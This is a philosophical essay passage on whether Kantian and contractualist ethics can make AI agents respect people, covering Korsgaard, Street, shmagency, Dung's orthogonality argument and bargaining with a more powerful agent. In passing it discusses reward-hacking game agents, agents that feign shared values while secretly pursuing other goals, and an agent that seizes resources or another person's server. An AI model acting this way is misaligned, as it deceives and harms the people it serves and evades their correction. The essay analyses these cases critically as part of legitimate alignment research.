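McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, makes two main criticisms of the system of Kim and colleagues. The first is that it asks too much of machines, which would have to judge what is rational to believe, understand an agent's reasons, and imagine a world where everyone shares them. This objection is already weaker, because language models now do all of these things, even if Gemini did some of them clumsily.

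The second ground is that the three principles allow people to be used. McDonald gives two examples:

- In "Lock", a driver buys a self-driving car under a contract that keeps the doors locked unless whatever she is about to do will benefit the most people. She agreed to it, everyone could sign such contracts, and the arrangement maximises welfare. McDonald thinks it is still wrong, because it treats her future self as a mere means.
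- In "Veer", everyone agrees that when a crash is unavoidable, a car may swerve into a group of pedestrians smaller than the number of people inside it. This also passes all three principles, although the car sacrifices bystanders to save its passengers.

McDonald's remedy is to give the formula of humanity a larger role, but he doubts that a machine could apply it. The machine would have to recognise persons, and philosophers disagree about what makes something a person. It would also have to distinguish using someone as a means from using them merely as a means. He thinks both tasks require ethical insight, which formal rules and a factual description of the world do not supply.

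Lindner and Bentzen's formal rule for this has two readings, which disagree about Veer. On the first, the car does not treat the pedestrians as means, because their deaths do not help to save the passengers, who would survive just as well if everyone on the pavement jumped clear. The car may therefore swerve. On the second, it does treat them as means and may not swerve. Someone has to choose the reading, and also decide who belongs in the model and what affects them well or badly. Olson makes a similar criticism, calling the notion of being affected "informal and subjective". Applying the rule therefore still requires ethical insight, because the model cannot be built without it.

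Defenders of Kim and colleagues could instead deny that Veer is wrong. If everyone has given informed consent to a policy that lowers everyone's risk of dying, it is not obvious that the car uses anybody merely as a means. Lock is harder to defend because the driver is trapped now, even if she consented earlier.

McDonald also worries that moral principles have exceptions, which strict logic handles badly. In a contribution to *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), Hooker answers that the principles apply to an action together with its reasons, so the test already covers the exceptions. For example, lying to amuse and lying to defraud are different plans and get different verdicts. This is a good answer as long as the agent has stated its reasons correctly, so the problem of describing maxims remains.

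A language model might supply the missing insight, since it has learned from human writing how people use phrases such as "merely as a means". It could choose sensible descriptions and identify the driver in Lock as trapped. But the system's safety would then depend on the model's judgment. Even if a theorem prover shows that a verdict follows from a maxim and a list of facts, the model may have chosen the wrong maxim, or one that did not actually move the agent to act.

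## Whether rational principles bind an artificial agent and protect people

An agent that wanted to apply the Kantian tests honestly would not look for a convenient description of its actions. Designers can try to train that honesty into it, but some constructivists think any agent that can reason about its goals is already committed to respecting people, whatever goals it started with. If they are right, even a machine whose training had gone wrong might conclude that it should leave people alone.

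Rational principles would protect people only if the principles bind the artificial agent, so that it makes a mistake when it ignores them, and the agent also acts on them. Being bound doesn't guarantee acting accordingly, since people regularly break promises that they know bind them. Most of the philosophical work is about whether the principles bind.

### From acting on a reason to valuing everyone

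Korsgaard gives the best-known version of the argument in *The Sources of Normativity*, a set of lectures from 1992. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A reflective agent does not simply act on its strongest impulse. It can step back and ask whether the impulse gives it a reason to act.
2. To answer, it needs a principle for choosing among its impulses. The principle comes from what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which the agent values itself and finds its actions worth doing.
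3. Any particular identity may be optional. Someone can stop thinking of herself as a soldier or a Catholic. But she needs some identity, because without one she would have no reasons and could not act.
4. That need comes from being a reflective creature, which Korsgaard, following Kant, calls her humanity. Her particular identities matter only if it matters that creatures like her have something to live by. So whenever she acts for a reason, she places a value on her own humanity.
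5. Other people have the same humanity, and reasons are not private property. She must therefore value humanity in everyone.

We already talk as if identities carry obligations. "A psychiatrist doesn't violate the confidence of her patients" is a rule, although it contains no "ought". Someone who says "I couldn't live with myself if I did that" is describing what her identity rules out. But Korsgaard admits that having an identity does not make anyone moral, since a person could think of herself as the steward of her own interests and live as an egoist. In Korsgaard's account, morality comes from the value of humanity.

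Critics mostly reject the later steps of the argument, especially the last, but for a machine the first step may already fail. Korsgaard contrasts people with animals, whose desires determine what they do. She argues that even a person who follows every passing desire treats each one as a reason, and so has adopted a principle. The pi-calculating machine described earlier is closer to the animal, because it takes whichever action it calculates should yield the most digits, without endorsing anything. A language model at least produces sentences in which it questions an impulse before acting, but Korsgaard's argument applies to it only if those sentences are connected to how it chooses.

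Readers have also doubted that valuing anything commits you to valuing yourself. Perhaps nothing would be valuable without choosers, but something can make other things valuable without being valuable itself, as an illness makes its cure valuable though nobody values the illness. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, answers that we normally show that we value people by treating what they care about as worth pursuing, so if you pursue your own interests just because they are yours, you already value yourself in this way.

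That is a good answer for someone who values her ends because they are hers. A machine could instead regard digits of pi as valuable in themselves, and see itself as a device for producing them. Kant would say the machine was wrong, because he thinks the things we desire have value only because we desire them. But the machine could reject this view without contradicting itself.

### From my agency to yours

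An agent that values its own humanity may still not care about yours, and Korsgaard concedes that consistency alone does not require it to. If being a chooser makes my ends worth pursuing, it does the same for yours. Consistency can therefore require me to admit that your desires give you reasons, just as mine give me reasons, but it cannot make me share your reasons. For example, two chess players each know that the other has a reason to win, but neither has a reason to help the other win.

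Korsgaard instead draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was in principle incommunicable, because there would be no difference between using a word correctly and merely feeling like using it. She thinks reasons are public in a similar way. If I call your name in the street, you can walk on, but only by ignoring me, and you will probably feel like giving me an excuse.

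In Korsgaard's main example, you are tormenting me, and I ask how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it and would think the other person was obliged to stop. You would think so just because you are a person, and I am a person too. Korsgaard concludes that you have therefore admitted that you are obliged to stop tormenting me.

An egoist could reply that people find it hard to resist one another, but that this is a psychological fact and obligates nobody. Korsgaard answers that the argument would fail only if you did not see yourself as one person among others, which would require hearing other people's words as mere noise.

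This seems too quick. On her own account, Wittgenstein's argument allows a personal language as long as someone else could learn it. Similarly, you might understand my reasons perfectly well without sharing them. A language model, for example, can translate a plea for mercy, summarise it, and explain why the speaker would resent being ignored, but the plea will change what the model does only if something in the model responds to pleas. "How would you like it?" also has less force for a program that would not mind, perhaps because its operators can restore it from a backup.

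In a later book, *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard gives another argument, which Walden (2018), in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, calls ingenious but unsound. It starts from cases where people act together. When a teacher and a student agree on a time to meet, each has to treat the other's reasons as bearing on the decision, and Korsgaard thinks this involves respecting the other's humanity. Even if you never deliberated with anyone else, you would have to deliberate with yourself, because your present and later selves have to carry out plans together. She argues that you can't limit your respect to yourself, because your actions make you who you are, so before you act there is no settled self to single out. She concludes that you must respect humanity in general.

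Walden replies with an example of two homesteaders on a prairie with no property lines. One has barely started his house when his neighbour suggests they build together. He can sensibly say that he would rather work on his own house, although it does not exist yet and nobody has decided where it will end. Walden also compares the argument to the puzzle about baldness. No exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, but it does not follow that everyone is bald. Likewise, there may be no sharp line around the people I deliberate with, and you may still clearly not be one of them.

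This objection matters in practice for artificial agents. A program that runs as thousands of copies and hands unfinished work to later versions of itself has good reason to treat those copies and versions as partners, but it could respect all of them without extending that respect to people.

Walden thinks the argument in *Self-Constitution* is weak because it treats agency as solitary. He suggests that you can be an agent only if other people can interpret what you do, and that this obliges you to recognise their special authority. He derives a general duty of respect from this, but not a long list of duties. This is a more promising start, but the interpreters might not have to be human. Machines that worked mostly with other machines might get all the interpretation they needed from one another.

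### A torturer who reasons perfectly

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that an agent's reasons depend on its standpoint, but she denies that every standpoint leads to morality. By her definition, quoted in Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, something is a reason for you if the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of your other judgments about reasons.

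*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a university course handout, explains what this scrutiny involves. Suppose you judge that you have conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and that flying is the only way. Street thinks you cannot also judge, in full awareness, that you have no reason at all to get on a plane. If you said so, you would not count as valuing getting to Rome.

Another rule is needed when a person's judgments about reasons conflict. For example, Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her, and also to live a long and healthy life. These judgments conflict because the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic, though she does not know they are in it. Street sides with whichever judgment is more deeply Beth's, which depends on how strongly Beth holds it and how close it is to the centre of her other judgments about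 reasons. Presumably that is the judgment about living a long and healthy life, so Beth should not eat the chili.

The imaginary Caligula, who values torture above everything else, passes this scrutiny easily. His love of torture is strong and central, and nothing else he values counts against it. Scrutiny can show him that he is about to eat a poisoned dinner, or that his methods kill people sooner than he would like, but it can't give him a reason to stop torturing them. He already knows that his victims suffer, and their suffering is what he enjoys.

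Street has several replies to people who find this repugnant. Hardly any real person could have such perfectly consistent values. If we imagined such a creature in full detail, it might seem so alien that we would be less sure what reasons it has. And the rest of us have plenty of reason to stop Caligula, even if he has no reason to change what he does.

These replies help much less with machines. Human beings share an evolutionary history and mostly grow up among other people, so perfectly coherent torturers are rare. Artificial agents need not share that history, and a program that maximises a utility function is coherent by design. The problem can arise even if nobody wants a cruel machine, because the pi-calculating machine is also an ideally coherent eccentric and would be just as immune to criticism as the torturer. We would have good reason to stop it but might not be able to.

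Humean constructivism therefore makes people no safer than plain desire does, because in both cases what the agent does to us depends on the values it started with. The procedure can even make things worse. If training leaves an agent with a deep commitment to finishing its tasks and a shallow, scattered reluctance to hurt people, the agent is inconsistent before it reflects, and sometimes gives up a task to avoid hurting someone. Street's rule for conflicts favors the stronger and more central value, so an agent that applies it concludes that its reluctance was the mistake, and finishes its tasks whenever the two conflict. The same process would improve an agent with deep concern for people and a shallow obsession with its tasks.

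The course handout also questions whether the rule is as neutral as Street believes. Street says the rule only reflects the fact that we are asking about Beth's own reasons, and that Beth is to be identified with what she values most deeply. The handout argues that nothing in the bare idea of valuing requires us to settle conflicts this way. Designers who built the rule into a machine would be making an ethical choice on its behalf.

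In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) tries to recover more objectivity from Street's theory. He proposes that a judgment is objective if it holds across different standpoints, even though it is not independent of all standpoints. He thinks this fits how people treat moral questions. In an experiment by Jennifer Wright and colleagues, people treated the acceptability of first-trimester abortion as an objective matter in only 15% of cases, but the acceptability of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday in 60% to 85%. Objectivity that comes in degrees may be all that ordinary moral talk needs. But it gives little protection against a machine, because we cannot infer from agreement across human standpoints what holds from a standpoint no human has occupied.

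### Declining to be an agent

Korsgaard would say that Caligula does make a mistake, because he violates a commitment that comes with acting at all. Her view is a form of constitutivism, which holds that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of what it is to act. The rules of chess are similar, in that someone who moves a bishop like a knight is no longer playing chess.

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent. Someone could play "shmess" instead of chess, a game with slightly different rules, and would need a reason to prefer chess. Enoch's "shmagent" is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever feature the norms of agency come from. If those norms come from a commitment to universal principles, the shmagent pursues goals without that commitment, and it can ask why it should be an agent.

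In *New Shmagency Worries*, Leffler (2019) sets out the objection as a short argument. If constitutivism is true, we cannot escape the features of agency that explain our reasons. But we can escape them by being shmagents, so constitutivism is false.

The standard reply, which Leffler credits especially to Luca Ferrero, is that we can't escape agency. You can quit a game of chess by doing something else, but you can't quit agency that way, because doing something else is still acting. Even wondering whether to give up agency is an exercise of it. The question of why one should be an agent is therefore self-defeating, since anyone who asks it is already an agent.

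Enoch accepts that we can't help being agents, but replies that inferring "You should do this" from "You inescapably do this" is no better, "not even the tiniest little bit", than inferring it from "You do this". He also objects that Ferrero treats the sceptic as a real person who can be caught in a contradiction. For Enoch, the sceptic represents a gap in the theory, and showing that she is a hypocrite does not fill it. Leffler thinks Ferrero can withstand both objections, because Ferrero uses inescapability only to block the sceptic's question and can look elsewhere for an explanation of why the norms have force.

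Other constitutivists deny that they need to give anyone a reason to be an agent. They argue that if being an agent gives you reasons, you have them whether or not you have a reason to be an agent. This seems right about creatures that are agents, but it leaves open whether the kind of agency we can't escape gives us any moral reasons.

Evan Tiffany grants that agency may be inescapable in a thin sense, such as being able to act for reasons. But Korsgaard's agency is much thicker, since it includes a commitment to the categorical imperative, and Tiffany argues that it is not obviously inescapable. Leffler thinks this begs the question, because a constitutivist can insist that there is only one relevant kind of agency and that it includes the commitment. But Leffler then argues that shmagents could be sophisticated enough to have practical reasons of their own without being agents, so the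 objection still stands.

In debates about people, the shmagent is an imaginary creature, but an engineer can build something close to one by designing a system that predicts, plans and acts in the world without any commitment to universal principles. The reply that it is self-defeating to ask why one should be an agent doesn't apply to this system, because the system never needs to ask. It can keep carrying out its plans, and its goals are unaffected if what it does doesn't count as action. Hooker's claim that unethical behaviour is not action has a similar weakness.

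Constitutivists can fairly defend their theory by saying that it was never about such systems, but people whom those systems might harm would still need some other protection.

### Two problems that would remain

Even if agency is inescapable for machines as well as for us, Kantian constructivism would still face two problems, according to Samuel (2023) in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*. He sympathizes with what he takes to be its purpose, which is to explain why moral facts bind us when facts about numbers do not. Korsgaard explains this by saying that moral requirements come from our own capacity to decide what to do.

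Samuel's first worry is that definite rules cannot be derived from agency alone. Hegel made a similar complaint about Kant, and Street makes it about Korsgaard. Even if every agent must act on some law, this does not determine which law, just as the capacity for language does not determine whether a child speaks English or Spanish. A machine might accept that it must act on principles and still have very few actions ruled out.

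The other problem is that Korsgaard's view may not explain what we owe to each other. If I promise myself to smile at strangers and then scowl at you as I walk past, I have broken a promise that involves you, but I have not wronged you. Samuel fears that all my duties are like this on Korsgaard's view, because my authority over myself comes first and you matter because my own commitments require me to treat you well. Korsgaard wants to avoid this result, and Samuel claims only to raise a doubt about whether she can.

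Whether an agent owes a duty to itself or to the people it affects would affect how we live with it. Suppose the research agent leaves your server alone only because taking it would compromise the agent's own integrity. It then owes the duty to itself, and you have no claim against it. If it owes the duty to you, you can demand that it stop taking the server, complain if it does not, and release it from the duty by giving permission. People need to be able to make such claims if they are going to correct the agent.

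Samuel's remedy is to treat agency as social from the start. Following Fichte and Hegel, he argues that we become able to step back from our impulses only through other agents who recognise us and whom we recognise in return. Particular duties then come from the forms of life in which we recognise one another. In a courtroom, for example, a witness may report what she saw but may not repeat hearsay. Someone who wanders in and starts talking from the stand isn't a witness, because nobody there has recognised him as one. Samuel thinks being a person similarly means belonging to a community that people have built over centuries and are still building.

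This helps a designer, since an artificial agent could have duties through roles that people recognise and can change. But it gives up the original hope that respect for humanity follows from agency itself. Such respect is instead an achievement of particular societies, and an agent that grew up outside them might not share it. Samuel also admits that people who find their society oppressive will be uncomfortable with a theory that seems to leave them so dependent on it.

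### Smith's helpful ideal agents

The philosopher Michael Smith tries to reach Korsgaard's conclusion from premises much closer to Hume's. He takes agents to be things whose function is to realise their desires. An ideal agent does this as well as possible, so it must be able to know what the world is like and to get what it wants, whatever that is.

These capacities can conflict. Suppose an agent badly wants to believe that it will recover from an illness. It could satisfy that desire by ignoring the test results, but then it would no longer be good at knowing what the world is like. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must also have a strong desire not to interfere with its use of these capacities.

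Smith then argues that long pieces of reasoning and long projects depend on a later self who can finish them, so an ideal agent wants its later selves to have the capacities they need. It therefore wants to help them as well as not to interfere with them. Finally, he argues that it would be arbitrary to stop at oneself. Other agents' capacities can also depend on what the ideal agent does, so it wants to help them and not to interfere with them either. Each of us has reason to do whatever our ideal counterpart would want us to do.

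If this works, Caligula lacks desires that every ideal agent has, so he is not an ideal agent, however well his desires fit together. We could then criticise him without appealing to any value outside agency.

Critics can object to the last step on the same grounds as Korsgaard's critics. They can say that my later self will finish my work and you won't, so it is not arbitrary for me to look after my later self and ignore you. Leffler also lists Smith's theory among the targets of the shmagency argument.

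Smith's argument faces another difficulty at an earlier step when it is applied to machines. Smith needs the desire not to interfere because creatures like us are prone to wishful thinking, in which hopes influence beliefs. An engineer could prevent this in a machine by ensuring that the part that forms beliefs receives no input from the part that stores goals. The machine would then keep its capacities in harmony without a desire not to interfere, so there would be no such desire to extend to other people.

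An actual machine may lack the desires that its ideal counterpart has. By Smith's standard, such a machine may be a defective agent, much as a blunt knife is a defective knife, but if it is content to be defective, the standard does not motivate it to improve. Builders could still use Smith's conclusion as a target and train a machine to help and not interfere, but then this behaviour would come from the training, whereas Smith wanted it to follow from the nature of agency.

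### Would a capable machine revise its goals?

All of these arguments work only if a machine can change its mind about what to pursue. Totschnig argues in *Fully autonomous AI* that such machines are possible. Engineers usually call a car autonomous if it can find its own way to a destination, but philosophers use the word for the stronger ability to decide one's own goal or principle. Most writers on the long-term risks of AI think no machine would rationally change its final goal, because an agent that gives up a goal is less likely to achieve it.

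Totschnig thinks this view depends on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. He argues that a general artificial intelligence, like a human being, would develop an understanding of the world and of itself, and that its final goal might well change as it does so. He also asks how confident we can be that a machine able to give itself its own law would include respect for human beings in that law.

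Steve Petersen gives one reason for some confidence. Goals that are safe for people are probably too complicated to write down in advance, so a machine would have to learn them, and learning a goal involves reasoning about it. Petersen adds that a very intelligent machine would see no sharp line between its own goals and other agents' goals, much as there is none between its present and later selves. Its reasoning about what to pursue might therefore be ethical reasoning. This argument has the same structure as Korsgaard's later one, and Walden's answer about baldness also applies to it, since a blurred line between your goals and mine does not make them the same. But Petersen's claim is about what a machine would probably come to want, so it could be true of many machines even if ignoring us involved no error.

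Peter Railton makes a different prediction, based on how minds develop. He points to evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones, and suggests that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation is closely connected to learning to respond to evidence in general. If so, a system with high general intelligence would tend to learn both, and we could not easily remove its moral sensitivity "without serious impairment" of its other abilities.

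In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that Railton, along with Müller and Cannon, confuses understanding morality with caring about it. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, so it is compatible with a superintelligence that could answer moral questions better than anyone. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it will still have no motive to act on its answers or revise that goal.

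But people do revise their final goals, so Dung has to explain why machines would be different. He suggests that machines' final goals may be more like basic human drives, such as the need for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. He also thinks that the goals of many current AI systems come from processes separate from their reasoning, which may not be true of people.

Some philosophers accept moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must feel some motivation to do it. Olle Häggström combined this view with the claims that there are objective moral truths (moral realism) and that we can know them. Together, these premises seem to imply that a superintelligence would know the moral truth and be motivated by it. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about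 41% towards internalism, though Dung points out that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what we may call a moral judgment. Internalists accept that a superintelligence could say "killing is wrong" and then turn everyone into paperclips. They deny only that it made a genuine moral judgment, which, Dung remarks, "is not comforting."

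This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks a superintelligence must be moral. Railton's claim is weaker, because he describes what tends to develop and allows for exceptions. Dung also offers some evidence against this weaker claim. Most advanced AI systems are trained with reinforcement learning, and engineers can train a system to maximise almost any reward function very well. Programs that play video games often find ways to collect points without playing as intended, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely, and their skill does not lead them to evaluate whether the score is worth maximising.

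But a video game is a narrow environment. Dung leaves open whether every reward could train a system to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems, or only some. He also assumes that the reward function determines a trained system's final goal. It seems possible that training can instil a different goal. If so, we can infer less from video games about the goals capable machines will have, but that uncertainty is no reason to expect those goals to be morally right.

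Luise Müller draws a similar distinction for present-day AI agents in *AI Agents and the Hard Problem of Moral Normativity*. She points to agents that pretend to share our values while secretly pursuing something else, and concludes that they may have become morally competent, but that their competence is "fickle". She proposes aiming for agents that are partly constituted by moral norms, which is close to what Korsgaard says we already are. This is the right target, but the proposal doesn't include a way for an engineer to reach it or to distinguish such an agent from a good imitation.

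The philosopher Tim Mulgan warns in *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) that it could be bad for us if rational machines do come to agree about what is worth pursuing, as the optimists expect. He thinks a machine can reliably benefit people only if it knows first-hand what it is like to have goals that can fail and experiences that can hurt. Such a machine would have to be a rational agent, and if Kant is right, rational agents' values converge. If those shared values gave humans no importance, a machine built to be our friend could reluctantly disregard our interests, and we would be worse off than if we had left it with its original desires.

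Mulgan simplifies Kant, whose principle mostly limits how agents pursue their ends and leaves them free to want different things. A follower of Korsgaard would add that agents who converged on her principles could not leave people out, because every agent has to value the capacity to choose, and people have that capacity. So our protection depends on her particular argument, including the disputed step from valuing one's own agency to valuing other people's, and not just on a machine's ability to reason about its goals and change them.

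Even then, a superintelligence might regard our choices much as we regard a worm's. Unlike Kant, Korsgaard argues that we must value all sentient animals as ends in themselves. She denies that our ability to act morally makes us nobler than other animals, since it also lets us act badly. A machine that accepted this would have to care about us however simple we seemed to it. But her argument begins with creatures who treat what is good for them as important, and it is unclear whether anything is good or bad for a machine.

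## Deriving an agent's goals from what people could agree to

If designers can't count on a machine to reason its way to respecting people, they can do the reasoning before they build it. They or the public work out which principles people with different interests and values could all accept, and the designers then train an agent to follow them. The principles depend on who takes part in the agreement, what they know, and what happens to them if they fail to agree.

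### Rawls, Scanlon and Gauthier

In John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains that they don't know their own or anyone else's status, race, gender, wealth, abilities, education or psychological dispositions. They know only the characteristics and interests that they share as free and equal moral persons. Rawls assumes that each person simply wants to do well. Even without kindness, they have a reason not to favour the rich, because they might not turn out to be rich themselves.

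Rawls argues that they would choose two principles, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* sets out. The first is that everyone has the same full set of basic liberties. The second is that social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and benefit the least advantaged most. The liberties come first, so a society may not give up a minority's freedom of speech in return for higher wages.

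T. M. Scanlon does not use the veil of ignorance in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). People know who they are, and each wants to find principles that others with the same aim could accept. An action is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To test a principle, we compare the objections that someone in each position could raise against it with the objections that people in other positions could raise against the alternatives. Small objections from many people do not add up to outweigh a large one. In Scanlon's example, heavy equipment has fallen on a technician at a television station and is giving him painful shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Each viewer would miss only a few minutes, so none of them has an objection as strong as his.

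In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tries to derive morality from self-interest. The parties to the agreement know exactly who they are and what they can do, and each accepts limits on its behaviour only if it expects to gain from the arrangement. A party's concession is the fraction of its greatest possible gain that it gives up, and the parties divide the gains so that the largest concession is as small as possible. The procedure needs only the parties' desires and what each would get without an agreement.

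### Choosing between three policies

Suppose an AI system will allocate medical care among three equally large groups, and its designers have to choose one of three policies. The invented numbers below measure how well each group does.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total | Worst off | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 90 | 80 | 10 | 180 | 10 | 72,000 |
| Mixed | 60 | 55 | 40 | 155 | 40 | 132,000 |
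| Floor | 50 | 50 | 45 | 145 | 45 | 112,500 |

An agent that adds up satisfaction chooses Growth. John Harsanyi thought that self-interested people behind a veil would do the same. If you are equally likely to belong to any of the groups, your expected satisfaction is 60 under Growth, about 52 under Mixed and about 48 under Floor.

Rawls's parties would choose Floor, because they look only at the worst position under each policy, a rule called maximin. Rawls thought this rule suited them because they have no basis for estimating their chances, care much less about gains above a decent minimum, and might otherwise end up with a life they could not accept. The last reason is convincing if a score of 10 means going without medical care, but much less so if it means a slightly longer wait.

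Maximin can also impose large losses on some groups for a small gain to the worst off. If Growth gave group C 44 units instead of 10, maximin would still favor Floor, although the other two groups would lose 70 units so that C could gain one. Derek Leben has defended a Rawlsian way for self-driving cars to distribute unavoidable risks of harm, and PhilPeople lists a paper in which Geoff Keeling argues that we have reason to reject Leben's approach.

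On Scanlon's test, a member of group C can object that Growth leaves her with 10 when Floor would give her 45. A member of group A can object that Floor gives him 40 less than Growth. His loss is slightly larger, but he would still have 50 under Floor, while she would have only 10 under Growth, and Scanlon lets us give extra weight to the objections of people who are badly off. That seems to rule out Growth. Floor gives C 5 more than Mixed but gives A 10 less and B 5 less, so Mixed may be the hardest policy to reject. Scanlon offers no formula, however, and someone could reasonably argue for Floor.

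If the groups simply voted for whichever policy gave them most, A and B would outvote C and choose Growth.

*Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, uses simple cases to explain the Nash bargaining solution, the standard rule in bargaining theory. The solution is the arrangement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get if talks failed. Suppose two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving every token to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would never agree to it. The product is largest when each gets five tokens.

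If all three groups would get nothing without an agreement, their gains are the numbers in the table, and the product is largest under Mixed. If A and B could instead get 40 each without C, while C would still get nothing, the gains under Growth are 50, 40 and 10, with a product of 20,000. The product is 12,000 under Mixed and 4,500 under Floor, so the bargain now selects Growth. The result changes because A and B have less need of C's agreement, even though the people in C are no less ill than before.

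### Bargaining with a much stronger agent

In labour disputes, too, workers get a better deal when they can easily find other jobs, and management gets one when it can easily hire other workers. This advantage is more worrying when one party is a very capable machine.

Suppose an agent and a group of people can produce 100 units together. Alone, the agent would get 90 and the people 5, so cooperating adds 5 units. Splitting this surplus equally gives the agent 92.5 and the people 7.5. The Nash solution and Gauthier's rule both produce this split, since each side could gain at most the whole surplus and gives up half of it. Both sides gain, but the people end up with less than a twelfth of what the agent has.

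If the agent can seize all 100 units without loss, it has no reason to bargain, because no agreement can offer it more. If seizing them would destroy *c* units, the people keep a little bargaining power. Without an agreement, the agent would get 100 − *c* units and the people would get nothing. An agreement saves the *c* units, and splitting those equally gives the people *c*/2. They get 10 units if a fight would destroy 20, but only 2 if it would destroy 4. The agent therefore owes people less as it becomes better at overcoming their resistance.

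In a morality built from desires and power, people who have nothing to offer and can't do any harm have no claim on anyone who doesn't already care about them. Gauthier largely accepts this, and says that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage.

Gauthier does try to rule out seizure. Adapting an idea from John Locke, he says that nobody may bring to the bargain what they gained by making others worse off. This restores the starting point of 90 and 5, so the people get 7.5 again. But he also wants to show that even the stronger party has a self-interested reason to accept this limit. His main argument is that people won't willingly keep an agreement forced on them, but an agent that doesn't need their willing cooperation can ignore this.

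Fair starting conditions protect the weak by preventing the strong from using their power to shape the agreement. Behind the veil, nobody knows whether they will be the stronger party, so no one can use a threat to get a better deal. A cautious party that could turn out to be either the agent or the people would split the 100 units equally. On Scanlon's test, the threat "I could take it from you anyway" gives the other person no reason to think a principle acceptable.

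An agent powerful enough to seize everything would have no selfish reason to accept either procedure. Its designers have to apply the procedure for it while they can still decide what it will want.

### Why Gabriel prefers fair principles to true ones

Designers also have to deal with disagreement among people. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that they should look for fair principles rather than the true moral theory. He thinks it very unlikely that any existing theory is the whole truth, because each either leaves a lot undecided or has implications that seem wrong to most people. Even a designer who had found the true theory could not convince everyone else with evidence and argument. Building it into a powerful machine would therefore impose one answer on people who reasonably disagree, which Rawls objects to, as mentioned earlier.

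People can agree on a principle for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Gabriel's main example is human rights. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they see them as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have a good record of preventing harm. Rights against violence have wide support but provide little guidance about what an agent should try to achieve, while rights to food, housing or health care, which provide more, have less support.

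He is cautious about claims that a consensus on AI already exists. Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the guidelines differed over what these words meant and whom they applied to. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in the debate.

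Gabriel also considers what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. He expects them to want AI that is safe and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests that they would want people to be able to control AI, because they value their own freedom, and that they would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. Under a strong version of the last principle, AI would count as aligned only if it benefited the world's worst-off people. People behind the veil would probably choose different principles for a personal assistant than for a system that runs public services.

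Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, apply this approach to two popular targets for alignment: that an AI system should do what people intend, and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither provides adequate guidance when a system deals with several parties in many different settings. They also think that the usual case for these targets overlooks the need to justify the system's behaviour to everyone it affects. For example, the research agent from an earlier section could finish its calculation sooner by taking over someone else's server. Its user may intend only that it finish quickly. That intention doesn't settle what the agent owes the server's owner, who could fairly ask why a stranger's intentions should govern what happens to her property.

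Gabriel and Keeling want the agent to follow principles that come from a fair process, and they think such principles can be complete and still vary with context. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also considers who sets rules about each party's claims, and suggests that the best principles are likely to come from fair public deliberation and to have people's active endorsement.

Gabriel also identified a technical obstacle in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a total and so fits utilitarianism more naturally than a theory of rights. Contractualism requires an agent to understand and test reasons, which was well beyond most artificial agents in 2020. Language models have since made it practical to try this approach.

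### Cheap rules and simulated agreements

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an agent should aim for the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they had unlimited time and information. Working this out usually takes too much effort, so they give the agent a set of methods that require less.

The methods differ in how closely they follow a real negotiation. People can actually bargain, as they do in a citizens' assembly. The agent can also simulate a bargain, using what it knows about each person, or reuse the result of an earlier one. Methods also differ in how much they settle at once. An agreement may cover a single case, set the weight that each person's welfare should get, or establish a rule for many similar cases. "Don't interfere with other people's property without permission" is a rule of this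 kind, and it takes little effort to apply. Levine and colleagues also include Kant's question of what would happen if everyone acted the same way, which they treat as a very abstract simulated bargain.

One way of making this precise uses the Nash product. For an arrangement x that affects N people, mutual benefit is

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

where Δu₁(x) is how much the first person gains compared with not cooperating, and so on. The agent chooses the method m with the highest value of

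E[ Δu₁(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ) ]

where xₘ is the arrangement that the method leads to, C is the cost of using the method, and E means the average over what the agent is unsure about. Suppose following a rule costs 1 and simulating a bargain costs 10. If the rule leads to an expected product of 20 and the simulation to 24, the agent should follow the rule, since 19 is more than 14. If the simulation would lead to 60, it is worth the cost.

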